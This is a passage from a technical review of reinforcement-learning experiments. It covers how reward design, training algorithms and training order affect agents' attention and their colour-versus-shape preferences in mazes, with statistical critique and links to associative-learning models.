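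Charraut and colleagues' third reward added a bonus for comfortable driving and incentives to drive fast but within the speed limit. Benabdelouahad and colleagues' complete reward, by contrast, did not include an incentive for speed. Agents with the third reward went furthest, at about 200% of the human's distance, but had the lowest comfort score, 35, compared with 50 for the navigation reward and 57 for penalties alone. Charraut and colleagues suggest that comfort was hard to learn and that the incentive for speed outweighed it. Rewarding an event therefore does not guarantee that the agent will produce more of it, since the result also depends on the other terms in the reward and on what the agent can easily learn.

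Differences in driving also complicate the comparison of attention. Benabdelouahad and colleagues let each agent drive, so after a second or two the agents could be in different places with different cars around them. A slow agent might attend less to the route only because it is still on a straight stretch of road. Beylier and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every Pong agent on the same inputs. Recording inputs from all three driving agents and feeding the same set to each network would remove it here too.

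### Attention to other vehicles when nothing is wrong

The second main finding concerns calm moments, which Benabdelouahad and colleagues define as having a time to collision above 2.4 seconds. They report that the agent with the complete reward gave other vehicles more attention then than the agent with the minimal reward did. They attribute this to the proximity penalty, which they think taught the agent to monitor other vehicles even when there was no danger. They call this a *vigilance prior*.

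Of the 50 scenes, 26 had enough calm moments for both agents. The agent with the complete reward gave vehicles more attention than the other agent did in 16 of these, and equal or less attention in the other 10. A fair coin tossed 26 times lands heads at least 16 times about 16% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence for a general effect.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also report that the agent with the complete reward gave vehicles 151% more attention on average, but this average covers only the 16 scenes in which it gave them more. Leaving out the scenes in which it gave them less guarantees a positive result. Percentage changes also exaggerate differences between small numbers. In one of the 16 scenes, attention rose from 0.6% with the minimal reward to 4.2% with the complete reward, which counts as an increase of 564%. That scene alone contributes almost a quarter of the sum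 used to calculate the average. An average difference in percentage points over all 26 scenes would be much more informative.

Even if the effect is real, the proximity penalty may not be the cause, because the complete reward also added terms for comfort and speeding. Attending to other vehicles could help an agent avoid sudden braking and so earn the comfort bonus. Separating these explanations would require training an agent on the minimal reward plus only the proximity penalty.

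Both agents attended more to other vehicles when a collision became more likely. In the 16 scenes where this link was strongest for the agent with the complete reward, its attention to them rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk. The agent with the minimal reward showed a similar rise, from 2.5% to 4.6%. Both rewards penalize collisions, so this penalty seems to be enough to produce some response to danger.

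In a few scenes the two agents responded in opposite ways. In one, attention to vehicles rose with risk for the agent with the complete reward (a correlation of 0.61) and fell for the other agent (−0.39). Chance may have contributed to this difference, although Benabdelouahad and colleagues argue that only the reward can explain it, because the agents had the same network design, training data and random seed. Once different rewards lead to different updates, the agents act differently and learn from different experiences, and small chance events can then increase the difference between them, even with a shared seed.

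### How far the driving results can be trusted

The biggest weakness is that the attention measurements come from only one trained agent per reward. The accuracy figures are averages over three seeds, but nobody measured how much attention varies between seeds. If two agents trained on the minimal reward could differ by 15 percentage points in their attention to the route, the drop from 33.5% to 16.4% could be explained without the change in reward. Testing the same agents on more scenes would not solve this, because measuring the variation between agents requires training more of them on each reward.

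The evidence for the basic reward is even more limited. It comes from three scenes and 157 time steps, compared with more than 3,600 steps for each of the other agents. The agent also crashed in two of the three scenes. With a failure rate of about 3%, an agent would crash in two of three randomly chosen scenes only about 0.3% of the time, so these scenes were probably unusually difficult for it.

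Benabdelouahad and colleagues report all three agents' attention to the road for only one scene. In that scene, the agent with the basic reward gave the road 48% of its attention, compared with 42% for the complete reward and 40% for the minimal one. The gap between the basic and minimal rewards was about 7 percentage points, but in the overall averages it was about 20. Some of the larger gap probably comes from comparing different scenes.

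The large difference between the basic and minimal rewards in attention to the route is still plausible, because an agent that earns nothing for following a route has less use for waypoints. The claim about vigilance is much less certain. Training five or ten agents per reward and testing them all on the same recorded inputs would show whether either result replicates.

### Influences other than reward

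An agent's attention also depends on how the training algorithm uses the reward. Guo and colleagues trained agents with different discount factors. At 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its value, while at 0.9999 it counts for 99.5%. In Breakout, all the agents earned points for the same events. Those trained with a factor of 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, those trained with 0.9999 attended mainly to the number of lives left, which matters only much later, and those trained with 0.99 attended to both.

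Changing the environment can also change what an agent attends to, even if the reward stays the same. Beylier and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated arm and press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. The agents received a picture and information about the arm's position and movement. When the buttons stayed in the same place, an agent could learn the arm movements for each one and hardly needed to see them. The ten agents trained in another version, where the buttons moved by up to 10 centimetres, attended significantly more to the buttons (p = 0.009) but performed much worse. When the researchers repeated the comparison with gradient maps, the difference was in the same direction but less conclusive.

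The choice of algorithm made a large difference in Breakout. Beylier and colleagues compared A2C and PPO with two algorithms that work differently. *DQN* (deep Q-network) learns to predict the return from each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. *QR-DQN* predicts a range of returns for each action instead of only the average. All four algorithms used the same network up to the output layer.

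At first, all the agents shifted their attention from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents turned back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. The bricks' large area inflates these figures for every agent, so it can't explain the gap. Skill doesn't explain it either, since QR-DQN reached about the same score as A2C and PPO, roughly 400. DQN levelled off at about 200.

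The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in the average score:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

An agent that normally scores 400 but scores 20 with the new colour has a Δr of −0.95. Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN agents, meaning they failed almost completely, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO agents. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks altered a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any of the agents. So attention to the bricks had correctly indicated which agents would fail. This result is stronger evidence than the agreement between attention and choice in Pong, because the researchers changed the object itself and observed the effect.

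Part of the difference between the algorithms comes from *experience replay*. DQN and QR-DQN store past steps in a memory and train on random samples from it, so they can learn from the same event many times. A2C and PPO train on recent experience and then discard it. Beylier and colleagues suspected that replay strengthens the influence of rare events involving particular patterns of bricks. They trained more agents with memories of 100 to 1,000,000 steps. Attention to the bricks was about 60% with the larger memories and only about 25% with the smaller ones, which is close to the level for A2C and PPO.

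DQN agents with smaller memories also coped better with the new brick colour. The effect on QR-DQN was weaker, so something else must contribute to its reliance on the bricks. Each memory size had only three agents, and the experiment did not test whether rare events were the reason. But it shows that a setting unrelated to the reward can more than double the attention an agent pays to an object.

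The algorithms also produced clearly different attention profiles in Atari Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, with R values between 0.80 and 0.93 across the four games. But the algorithms differed in settings such as the learning rate as well as in method, so these comparisons do not isolate the method's effect. For the same reason, an experimenter measuring the effect of a reward has to keep the algorithm, discount factor and memory size the same for every agent.

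## Whether agents learn to prefer a colour or a shape

If a rewarded object always has the same colour and shape, an agent can earn full reward by responding to either. Langosco and colleagues' agent seemed to choose by colour, while Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an apparent preference for a colour can come from a single colour channel in the agent's input, and that which channel it is can depend on the random seed.

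### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on yellow lines, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The researchers placed both objects at random, so position favoured neither.

That figure probably overstates the preference, because the line was harder to see than the gem. The agent's picture was 64 pixels wide and the mazes had up to 25 cells on each side, so a cell could be only 2 or 3 pixels wide. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the picture to this size erased the line in about half of the mazes they sampled, and the gem in about a fifth. If these losses are independent, only the gem is visible in 40% of mazes and only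 the line in 10%. An agent with no preference that went to whatever it could see would then choose the gem about 65% of the time.

Leaving out mazes where the line blocked the way to the gem also raises the gem's percentage, unless mazes where the gem blocked the way to the line are left out too. If each object blocked the other in a fifth of mazes, the agent with no preference would reach 74%. This is well below 89%, so the agent probably did favour the gem for its colour, but less strongly than the raw figure suggests.

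### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the dead ends from their 5-by-5 mazes, so neither object could block the path to the other, and redrew the lines and gems in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

Their first agent repeated the original result. According to an online summary of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, it reached the yellow gem before the red line 81% of the time, which is a full preference once accidental contact is taken into account. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their seeds, and tested each one in the same 1,000 mazes. They also replaced the red line with a green or blue one:

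| Alternative to the yellow gem | What the 100 agents chose |
|---|---|
| Red line | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Green line | Many preferred the line, and others preferred the gem |
| Blue line | All preferred the gem, but some became worse at reaching either object |

The same agents could appear to choose by colour in one test and by shape in another, which a simple preference for yellow or for lines does not explain. Agents that sought yellow should have chosen the gem every time, since none of these lines is yellow, and agents that sought lines should have chosen the line every time.

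Agents trained with the same procedure also differed in whether they preferred the green line. Agent-3016, named after its seed, preferred the green line, and Agent-3472 preferred the yellow gem. Both reached their preferred objects efficiently, so a loss of skill does not explain the difference.

### Yellow as two separate signals

The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called the red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue channel, so a yellow line on a black background appears in both red and green. A red line appears only in the red channel, and a green line only in the green channel. A blue line appears only in the blue channel, which the agent never needed for finding yellow lines.

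A simple model shows how this could produce the results. Suppose an agent's response to a line is $w_R$ if the line appears in the red channel, plus $w_G$ if it appears in the green channel. Training on yellow lines requires a strong total response, say $w_R + w_G = 1$, but leaves the division between the channels open. A gem has the wrong shape, so it gets only a fraction *m* of the response to a line of the same colour. The responses are then

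$$\text{yellow gem} = m, \qquad \text{red line} = w_R, \qquad \text{green line} = w_G.$$

If the agent goes to the object with the stronger response, agents with equally good training performance can make every combination of choices:

| $w_R$ | $w_G$ | $m$ | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Line | Gem |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Gem | Line |
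| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Gem | Gem |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.3 | Line | Line |

The first three agents are equally sensitive to shape, but an experimenter who used only the red line would conclude that the first prefers shape and the other two prefer colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested their channel explanation with a regression on 100 new agents, trained on yellow lines against a black background. They predicted how often each agent chose the yellow gem over the red line from how often it chose a green line over a red line. An agent that relies on the green channel should prefer both the gem and the green line to the red line, because it barely responds to the red line. The regression accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in how often they chose the gem (R² = 0.56).

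Each test used 1,000 mazes, so sampling error is at most about 1.6 percentage points and explains little of the remaining 44%. Differences in sensitivity to shape could explain more. In the simple model, the preference for green over red depends only on the channels, while the preference for the gem over the red line also depends on *m*. Agent-8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, like the agent in the last row of the table. The researchers suggest that Agent-8894 had learned about both colour and shape.

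A weakness of the regression is that both tests include the red line. An agent that responded poorly to that line for any reason would choose the alternative in both tests. A choice between a red gem and a green gem would better measure which channel an agent relies on, because the objects would have the same shape and neither would be the red line.

### How the background affects the choice

The green line attracted many more of the first 100 agents than the red line did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced this to the nine background textures, whose brightness varies across the three colour channels. An object is easier to pick out in a channel where the background is dark or uniform, so the textures could have pushed most agents towards the green channel. With a black background, the results for the red and green lines were much more alike. A grey background also removed the difference, although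 more agents lost skill in the tests.

The researchers trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background. They expected no confusion between colour and shape because the line is visible only in the red channel. In a test with a yellow line and a red gem, the yellow line looks exactly like the training goal in the red channel, so agents using that channel should have chosen it. About half of the agents pursued the gem instead.

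The researchers could not explain this, but another of their observations suggests a possible reason. Agents trained on red lines seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated them as walls. A yellow line appears in the green channel as well as the red, so some agents may have avoided it for the same reason. If so, an agent's choice depends on what it has learned to avoid as well as what it has learned to approach. Testing the red gem against a purple line, which appears in the red and blue channels, would show whether any extra channel has this effect or only green.

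### Rare agents among 512

To look for unusual agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents, again differing only in their seeds, to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so the agents could learn the task in more ways. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects and recorded its choices and average episode length.

Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow line. The two lines differ only in the blue channel, so these agents apparently ignored that channel. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when each line appeared in a single colour channel, but strongly favoured purple lines. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and stayed highly capable in every test. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

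A search through more than 11,000 measurements will find some strange values by chance. Agent-6406, for instance, slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but the researchers attributed this cycle to sampling error because its choices were close to even. Sampling error cannot explain a strong preference over 1,000 mazes, such as Agent-439's.

The frequency of such agents is much less certain. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Even if the rate is 1 in 500, an experimenter who trains 20 agents has only about a 4% chance of seeing one. A small study can therefore estimate what most agents prefer, but it can't rule out rare agents with very different preferences.

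### Agents that relied more on shape

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of their 12 goal objects, without distractors. Judging by average Elo scores, the agent trained on a red cross favoured crosses much more than red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds.

Across the 12 agents, shape had more influence than colour on average. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Brown and Young also fitted a model to the choices of all 298 of their agents, including those with distractors or a second stage of training. It gives each feature a strength, which represents how readily training on that feature creates a preference for it:

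| Shape | Strength | Colour | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 | Blue | 4.8 |
| Ring | 6.1 | Red | 4.5 |
| Plus | 6.1 | Black | 1.6 |
| Diamond | 3.5 | | |

The shapes average 6.2 and the colours 3.6. Black, the colour of the walls, lowers the colour average, but even without it the colours average only 4.7. Diamonds are weaker than red or blue, so the preference for shape over colour holds on average for these particular features but not for every pair.

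Training on one shape can also change an agent's response to another, which Brown and Young call *feature confusion*. In their fitted model, training on diamonds raises the value of circles a little over a third as much as it raises the value of diamonds. Both are compact shapes in a cell of 16 by 16 pixels, so the agent may have learned to respond to something like a solid patch. An apparent preference for diamonds could then be a preference for a feature that diamonds and circles share.

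In the single-goal results, each shape was the goal for only three agents and each colour for only four. The contrast between the red cross and the red diamond is based on one agent for each, so it could be due to the random seeds. The fitted strengths are based on many more agents, so the high value for crosses is more convincing.

### Is the network responsible?

Langosco and colleagues, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek, both used IMPALA, a convolutional network with *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. Brown and Young used a plain network with three convolutional layers. They note that their result agrees with earlier findings that convolutional networks favour shape over colour, and cite *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) and *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018).

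Those findings do not easily apply to the mazes. The networks in the earlier study had already learned to classify photographs, and those in the later one developed a shape bias by learning multiple categories. But Brown and Young's single-goal agents started from random weights and learned about one object. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) adds that the early evidence for a shape bias may have depended on comparing shape only with colour.

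Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, tested whether such a bias comes from the network or the training. Their agent, which also had a convolutional network, moved around a simulated room and earned reward for bumping into the object that matched a word. In training, one made-up word always went with an object of one particular colour and shape, for example a black pencil. In the test, the agent heard that word and chose between two objects, for example a blue pencil and a black fork.

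An agent that had also learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose by colour, while one that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape. Hill and colleagues concluded that the shape bias in earlier studies probably came from the training data, because photograph collections contain many more categories based on shape than on colour.

Experiments on image classification also suggest that a plain convolutional network is not enough to produce a preference for shape. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the correct class perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures in which these features no longer went together, to see which one each network was using. Three very different kinds of network, including a residual one,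 all relied mainly on colour. For two of them, accuracy was close to 100% when answers were scored by colour, and at the chance level of 33% when they were scored by any other feature.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) compared AlexNet, a plain convolutional network, with ResNet-50, a residual network. When colour and shape both predicted the class, colour was easier to read than shape from the internal activity of either network. This was also true before training, which suggests that networks tend to build on features that are already available.

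However, a feature can be easy to read from a network's activity without determining the network's choices. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output an easy feature and a hard one. The networks output both correctly, yet the easy feature dominated their internal activity. The paper also found that some combinations of network, training method and task can reverse such biases. The difference in network could therefore still contribute to the disagreement between the maze studies, but this evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause. Training Brown and Young's network in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze would test the network's effect directly.

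### Can the agent see the shape?

Resolution probably affected the original result. In the largest mazes, where each cell is only 2 or 3 pixels wide, a line and a gem are little more than coloured dots, so the agent could hardly choose by shape.

Image resolution is a poor explanation for the rest of the disagreement. A cell was about 13 pixels wide in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze and 16 in Brown and Young's, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek confirmed that the shapes were still visible in the agent's picture.

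Resolution may help explain why some shapes worked better than others, though it isn't obvious how. Diagonal lines would distinguish both the cross and the diamond from the square walls, but the diamond was the weakest of the four shapes. Redrawing all the shapes with the same number of coloured pixels would show whether area accounts for some of the difference.

### A possible explanation from the floor

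Colour coding and background work together, because an object stands out in a channel only if its value there differs from the background's. Reversing the background from black to white reverses the channels in which a pure colour is visible:

| Object | Stands out from black in | Stands out from white in |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Green and blue |
| Green | Green | Red and blue |
| Blue | Blue | Red and green |
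| Yellow | Red and green | Blue |
| Black | None | All three |

On a black floor, a red cross and a blue cross appear in different colour channels. An agent that has learned to find red crosses through the red channel receives no signal there from a blue cross, so it can hardly generalise by shape. On a white floor, both appear as identical dark crosses in the green channel. An agent that relied on that channel would treat them alike and would have to use shape to tell either from a ring.

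If Brown and Young's floor is white, this could explain much of the disagreement, even if their network handles shape no differently. The explanation could be tested in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze. On a white floor, a yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line all stand out in the blue channel, where the two lines look the same. Agents trained on the yellow line should therefore choose the red line more often than they do on a black floor. If they still choose the gem, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The network's first layer can combine channels, for example by subtracting one from another, so an agent could still learn to recognise yellow.

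### Test pairs that separate the possibilities

A preference for a yellow line over some other object could be a preference for yellow, for one of its channels, or for lines. The original test cannot separate all of these, because an agent that seeks yellow and one that uses only the green channel will both choose a yellow gem over a red line. On a black background, four pairs are enough to tell apart agents that follow a single rule:

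| Test pair | Seeks yellow | Uses red channel | Uses green channel | Seeks lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Gem | Even split | Gem | Line |
| Green line or yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Even split | Line |
| Red gem or green gem | Even split | Red | Green | Even split |
| Yellow line or yellow gem | Even split | Even split | Even split | Line |

Real agents probably combine rules. The two gems differ only in colour and the two yellow objects only in shape, so those pairs measure each influence separately. The other two pairs show which influence is stronger when they conflict.

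An agent can also seem to prefer a colour when it has learned to collect objects in a particular order. The key-collecting agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* still took the blue key first about 93% of the time after the researcher removed the locks. When he added a constant to one layer's activity so that it resembled activity from later in the game, the agent went first to the green key, which came second in the training order, in up to 94% of trials. This suggests that the agent was choosing the next item in a learned order.

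The experimenter also has to check that the agent can still pursue a goal in the test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored agents on both the intended goal and a suspected proxy goal, in levels where the two goals led to different behaviour. Agents that did badly on the intended goal could still pursue the proxy, so they had not simply lost their skill. In a colour test, an agent that finds a lone yellow gem but wanders past a lone blue line may choose the gem over the line only because it does not respond to the line.

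## How the order of training forms preferences

Brown and Young also trained agents in two stages, first to reach one goal object and then, with the same network, to reach another object. An agent's preferences afterwards depended on both goals and, when the goals shared a colour or shape, on their order. To explain this, Brown and Young built a small mathematical model, *latent policy gradients*, which predicts an agent's choices from the list of goals it trained on.

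### What a second goal changes

One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. Afterwards it sought crosses, but it still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent that had trained only on the red cross. Neither blue objects nor diamonds appeared in the second stage's mazes, so that stage gave the agent no reason to avoid them.

Brown and Young call this *value persistence*. To check that it was general, they compared agents whose first goal had a given feature, such as blue, with agents trained identically except that another feature replaced it. The feature's average Elo score was much higher in agents whose first goal included it, whether or not the two goals shared their other feature.

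A feature shared by two successive goals changes what the agent learns from the second. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more than before, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. On average across the two-stage pipelines without distractors, preferences for shared features also grew stronger, and the preference for the second goal's new feature ended up weaker than it would have been if the goals had nothing in common.

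The training curves suggest why. In many pipelines the agent's reward dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some it hardly dropped, because the new goal had a feature the agent already sought. An agent that goes to red things will find a red cross from the first episode, since nothing else in the maze is red. Because it already gets most of the available reward, further training does little to make the network learn about crosses.

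Order matters when goals overlap. For example, agents often valued crosses much less if crosses came second in training. Brown and Young found no strong order effects when the goals had nothing in common. They also found that agents trained on more distinct features pursued more kinds of object, although most objects still scored below "no goal" on average.

These averages are less certain than a sample of 96 agents would suggest, because those agents began the second stage as copies of 12 earlier ones, eight of each. If the network trained on red diamonds happened to have an unusually strong preference for diamonds, all eight of its copies would have started with that preference.

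### Blocking and overshadowing

Psychologists know a similar pattern, called *blocking*, from *conditioning*, in which an animal learns that a cue predicts food or a shock. An animal that has already learned about one cue learns less about a second cue presented alongside it later. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, by Maes, Boddez and colleagues, describes Kamin's classic experiment. One group of animals heard a noise before each shock, and later got the noise and a light together before each shock. When the light then came on alone, these animals showed little fear, while a control group that had skipped the noise-only phase showed a lot.

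The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 explains this with one equation, which Navarro, in *RW1972*, writes with a separate salience for each cue. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_{j} V_j\Big)$$

$V_i$ is the strength of cue *i*, $\alpha_i$ is its salience, β is a learning rate, and λ is the strength the outcome can support. The sum runs over the cues present, so they share a single prediction error. Once the noise alone reaches λ, the error is zero and the light gains no strength.

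The equation also predicts *overshadowing*, in which two new cues trained together end up weaker than if each had been trained alone. Their strengths have to add up to λ and are proportional to their salience, so a cue with twice the salience of its partner gets two thirds of λ.

A short calculation shows how close this is to the maze results. Suppose that red, the diamond shape and the cross shape are equally salient cues, and let λ be 1. Training on a red diamond brings red and the diamond to 0.5 each. Training on a red cross then starts with an error of 0.5, which red and the cross split, so red rises to 0.75. The diamond stays at 0.5 because it is absent. The cross reaches only 0.25, half the value it would have reached without the first stage.

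*An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* simulates Kamin's design, in which a light and a tone predict food, and shows that the order of training matters. If the light is presented alone first, the tone gains almost no strength later. If the light and tone are presented together first, the tone keeps the strength it gained.

Blocking is less predictable in real animals. Maes and colleagues ran 15 experiments on mice and rats, most of them modelled on published studies and one an exact replication with a large sample, and found no reliable blocking. A follow-up, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising* (Maes, Krypotos and colleagues, 2018), disputed a critic's argument about the similarity of the cues. Similarity could in principle hide blocking, because training on A might also give some value to B. The maze agents' behaviour therefore parallels the equation,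 but it doesn't show that agents learn as rats do.

### From features to choices

Brown and Young's model describes each object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes in the tests. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 everywhere else. The model describes the agent by ten more numbers, the *latent weights* **w**, which stand in for the 4.8 million weights of the real network. An object's value to the agent is

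$$v = \phi \cdot S\mathbf{w}$$

S is the *saliency matrix*, a ten-by-ten table that is the same for every agent. It is unrelated to saliency maps. The product S**w** gives one value per feature, and the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of crosses.

When the agent can reach objects A and B, the model predicts that it will choose A with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A} + e^{v_B} + 1}$$

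The 1 represents the null outcome, whose value is fixed at zero. If there is only one object, the probability of reaching it is $e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$. The Elo scores follow the same rule in a different unit, with one unit of value equal to 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. Economists and AI researchers call an agent that chooses this way *Boltzmann-rational*.

### Training as a projection

The model then imitates policy-gradient training, but applies it to the ten latent weights. Let Π be the probability that the agent reaches the goal. Training increases

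$$J = \Pi + \tau\,h(\Pi), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The function *h* is the *entropy* of the choice, which is highest when the agent reaches the goal half the time and zero when it always or never does. Without this term, a higher value would always mean a higher Π, and the value would grow without limit. The temperature τ sets the term's strength. Brown and Young estimated τ from the agents' choices, so it differs from the small entropy bonus (0.01) that their PPO algorithm used during training.

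The gradient is a product of three factors:

- **From probability to objective.** Differentiating J gives $1 + \tau\log\frac{1-\Pi}{\Pi}$. Since $(1-\Pi)/\Pi = e^{-v}$, this is equal to $1-\tau v$.
- **From value to probability.** A small increase in *v* raises Π at the rate $\Pi(1-\Pi)$.
- **From weights to value.** Because $v = \phi\cdot S\mathbf{w}$, the gradient of *v* is $S^{\top}\phi$.

Together they give

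$$\nabla_{\mathbf{w}} J = (1-\tau v)\,\Pi(1-\Pi)\,S^{\top}\phi$$

Only the last factor has a direction, and it stays the same throughout a stage. Training therefore moves the weights along a straight line and stops when *v* = 1/τ. The fitted temperature is 0.698, so the goal's final value is 1.43, and the model predicts that the agent will reach a lone goal 81% of the time. Brown and Young interpret this as moderately effective behavior.

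Suppose a stage starts with weights $\mathbf{w}_0$. They must end at $\mathbf{w}_0 + aS^{\top}\phi$ for some number *a*, and requiring *v* = 1/τ gives

$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{w}_0 + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi\cdot S\mathbf{w}_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

All the weights that give the goal a value of 1/τ lie on a *hyperplane*, the equivalent of a plane in ten-dimensional space. Training moves the weights perpendicular to this hyperplane, so they end at the nearest point on it, called their *projection*. A second goal has its own hyperplane, and the second stage of training projects the weights onto it from wherever the first stage left them. Old values persist because the weights change only as much as the new goal requires.

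Multiplying the formula by S gives the change in the feature values, which is $SS^{\top}\phi$ times the remaining error, 1/τ − *v*, divided by a constant. The diagonal entries of $SS^{\top}$ are the feature strengths given earlier. If all the other entries were zero, each feature of the goal would change by its own strength times a shared error, exactly as in the Rescorla–Wagner equation.

The other entries account for the feature confusion described earlier. For example, the entry between cross and ring is −1.46, so training on crosses makes rings less attractive. The basic Rescorla–Wagner model has no such terms. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) lists effects that the model fails to predict because it never updates absent cues. In *backward blocking*, for instance, animals learn about cues A and B together, then about A alone, and respond less to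 B afterwards.

### An agent trained on a red cross

The fitted table for $SS^{\top}$ is enough to work out what the model predicts for any goal. The similarity between two objects is the sum of four entries, one for each pairing of a feature of one object with a feature of the other. For an agent trained on a red cross, with starting weights of zero, an object's value is 1.433 times its similarity to the red cross, divided by the red cross's similarity to itself:

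| Object | Similarity to a red cross | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4.516 + 8.882 − 0.414 − 0.414 = 12.570 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | 8.882 − 0.477 − 0.125 − 0.414 = 7.866 | 0.90 |
| Red ring | 4.516 − 0.414 + 0.449 − 1.456 = 3.095 | 0.35 |

If the agent chooses between a blue cross and a red ring, the three terms in the choice rule are $e^{0.90}$ = 2.45, $e^{0.35}$ = 1.42 and 1, which add up to 4.87. The agent should reach the blue cross about 50% of the time, the red ring 29% and neither 21%. It prefers the object with the goal's shape because the cross overshadowed red during training and acquired about two thirds of the goal's value.

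The fitted starting weight is −0.372, rather than the zero used above for convenience, which gives an untrained agent a slight tendency not to pursue anything. With this starting weight, the same calculation predicts 58% for the blue cross, 9% for the red ring and 33% for neither. The order of preference is the same, but the red ring's share is much smaller, so the percentages from the simpler version shouldn't be taken as the fitted model's predictions.

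### Two goals in sequence

The same table shows what happens with a second goal. These are the model's feature values for several pipelines, again starting from zero:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
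| The two goals alternating many times | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.60, so training on the red cross next has to add only 0.83, and part of that goes to red. The value of crosses ends up at 0.36, compared with 0.97 when the agent trains on the red cross alone and 0.82 when the red cross comes first. The contrast is larger with the fitted starting weight, where the value of crosses falls from 1.63 to 0.28. With a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no features, reversing the order changes each of the four feature values by at most 0.13.

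*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies the same kind of projection in a simpler setting, a linear model that learns one prediction task after another. It shows that training on each task to completion moves the weights to the nearest point that solves that task. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) describes this as the Kaczmarz method, a classical way to solve a system of equations by satisfying a few at a time.

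How much the model forgets depends on the angle θ between the tasks. When each task fixes a single direction, the squared error on the first task after learning the second is at most proportional to

$$\cos^2\theta\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

Interference between two tasks is zero when their directions are parallel or perpendicular and greatest when they are 45° apart. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the directions for a blue diamond and a red cross are about 96° apart, which is nearly perpendicular, so they barely interfere. Training on the red cross lowers the value of the blue diamond only from 1.43 to 1.30.

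The directions for a red diamond and a red cross are about 70° apart. In this case, the second stage of training raises the value of the red diamond from 1.43 to 1.67. This increase makes the old goal even more attractive to an agent choosing where to go, whereas in a prediction task it would count as forgetting because the answer is now too high.

Repetition should remove the effect of order. Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting shrinks towards zero when a model cycles through the same tasks, and *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) notes that randomising the task order also reduces forgetting. For the maze agents, alternating the reward between the red diamond and the red cross should produce the result in the last row of the table, whichever object is rewarded first. Brown and Young used pipelines with at most two stages, so they did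 not test this.

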